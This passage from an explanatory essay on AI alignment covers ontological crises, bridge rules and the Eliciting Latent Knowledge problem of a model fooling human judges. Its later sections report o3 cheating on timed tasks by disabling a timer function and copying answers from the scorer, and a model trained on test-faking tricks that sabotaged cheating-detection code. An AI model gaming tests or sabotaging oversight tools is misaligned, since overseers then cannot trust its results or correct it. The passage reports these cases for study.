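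Hibbard's approach requires a description of what to value, written before the agent has learned its model. In the example, the description is "the variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable fits it. For a real agent, it might be "John Smith is healthy", and the agent would have to find John Smith and his health in a model that nobody had seen in advance. The description might match nothing in the model, or several things. Hibbard acknowledges that his approach won't work in arbitrary environments and that he supports it only with examples.

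Defining an agent's utility over inferred states of the world removes its reason to cover a lens with a picture, but the agent protects whatever its bridge hypothesis identifies as those states. If the hypothesis is wrong, the agent can still produce the wrong outcome. The robot that failed to notice its new camera had a goal for the lamp itself, not for its camera readings, and it still turned the lamp up to twice the right brightness.

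### When the model changes

Even a good match can be lost when the agent improves its physics. Suppose designers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the motion of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum theory whose basic terms don't include atoms, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc (2011) calls this an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. A goal defined by percepts avoids the crisis, because the list of possible percepts stays the same. But as de Blanc points out, reward is only a stand-in for the changes in the world that designers care about.

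His solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A program looks for the pair of translations, one in each direction, that best allows each model to reproduce the other's movements and observations. The best result from ten runs translates the new positions like this:

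| New position | Old position |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent's goal survives because only the right end of the new corridor translates into the right end of the old one. A goal in the middle would be preserved less exactly, because the agent can see both ends but the middle positions all look alike. If the agent had wanted to stand at old position 3, it would now give new position 4 a value of 1 and new position 3 a value of about one half. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same.

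Kosoy and Appel object that a map from physics to the things an agent values "is essentially a bridge rule", with the same weaknesses as a bridge to percepts. An agent that wants paperclips may model the world as quantum fields, so it needs a map that finds paperclips among the fields. With that map, it can briefly state a hypothesis like "if all the paperclips are red, the fine-structure constant doubles", just as an agent with a camera can state one about black pixels. Simulators could also write false paperclips somewhere easy to read. Kosoy and Appel avoid the map by attaching value to computations, but Hibbard and de Blanc can't, so their agents need one bridge from the world to percepts and another from the world to what they value.

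### The diamond in the vault

A learned system can contain the right information and still mislead people. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a program trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted sensor readings look good. In their standard example, the cameras watch a diamond in a vault. Some plans keep the diamond safe and others let a thief replace it with a photograph, but both kinds look perfect on camera. The program may well have to represent the photograph to predict the images, so its internal state could reveal the theft, but nobody knows which part of that state to look at.

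The designers could train a second program, the reporter, to read this internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?", using cases that people have already judged. One possible reporter is a direct translator, which finds the part of the predictor's model that represents the diamond and answers from that. Another is a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the cameras would conclude. The direct translator corresponds to the distal reading of the box, and the human simulator to the proximal reading.

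The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two worlds with identical camera images. The diamond is still there in only one of them, but the human simulator gives the same answers in both.

Training may even favour the human simulator. Suppose there are 10,000 training cases, and in 20 of them a thief has fooled both the cameras and the people who supply the answers. The human simulator agrees with all 10,000 answers, but the direct translator correctly reports the 20 thefts, and training counts those reports as errors. If the designers find and remove those cases, both reporters get a perfect score, and the choice depends on which one is easier to learn. A translation might get longer as the predictor's concepts become less like ours, while a model of how people judge images would stay about the same length.

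More cameras would expose this thief, but a reporter could learn to simulate people with more cameras. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. This is closely related to de Blanc's translation problem, but de Blanc had both models written out in full, whereas here the predictor's model is spread over the numbers in a neural network.

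Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a way to avoid a full translation. The designers would study what causes the predictor to forecast an image of a diamond in cases they trust, then raise an alarm whenever something else causes that forecast. Both a photograph in front of the lens and a new guard who moved the diamond to a safer shelf would set off the alarm, so the method also needs a way to tell harmless changes from harmful ones.

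### Experiments on faked measurements

In 2023 Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the vault problem into a test for language models. They built four collections of text examples, each with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In some examples, all the measurements indicated success although the outcome didn't occur. Their methods for telling real successes from fakes beat simple alternatives on most of the collections, but fell short of the best possible performance. A network's internal state can therefore help to distinguish what happened from what the measurements indicate, at least when trusted examples are available.

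More recent evidence comes from AI systems that write software, for which the measurements are tests and timers. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30 percent) at a set of research tasks. In one attempt, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster. Instead, it wrote code that disabled a function the timer depended on and took the correct answer from the scoring program, which had already computed it. In a larger set of 1,087 attempts at other tasks, the rate was 0.7 percent. METR suggested that the rates might differ because o3 could read all of the scoring code in the research tasks.

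This fits Cohen's view that an agent needs a detailed model of the channel to exploit it. But a system that can read the scoring code also has more opportunities to cheat, whatever it is pursuing. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, o3 answered no every time. It could therefore tell the intended result from the measured one, so a better description of the goal might not have helped. The cheating doesn't show that o3 valued its score, because earlier training might have reinforced similar tricks and left a habit, as Turner's account would suggest.

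An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 shows that tampering by itself reveals little. The researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to fake test results, then trained it on programming tasks where the tricks worked. One trick made the testing program stop early and report success. The model learned to use the tricks and also began to misbehave in other situations. When asked to work on code for detecting this sort of cheating, it sabotaged the code 12 percent of the time.

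The researchers repeated the training with instructions that described the tricks as acceptable. The model still faked more than 99 percent of the results it could, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The two versions did the same thing to the tests and earned the same rewards, but they had learned different lessons about what the tests were for. Designers therefore can't tell which lesson a system has learned from a record of its rewards and tampering alone. Because the researchers supplied the tricks, the experiment doesn't show how often a system would discover them on its own.
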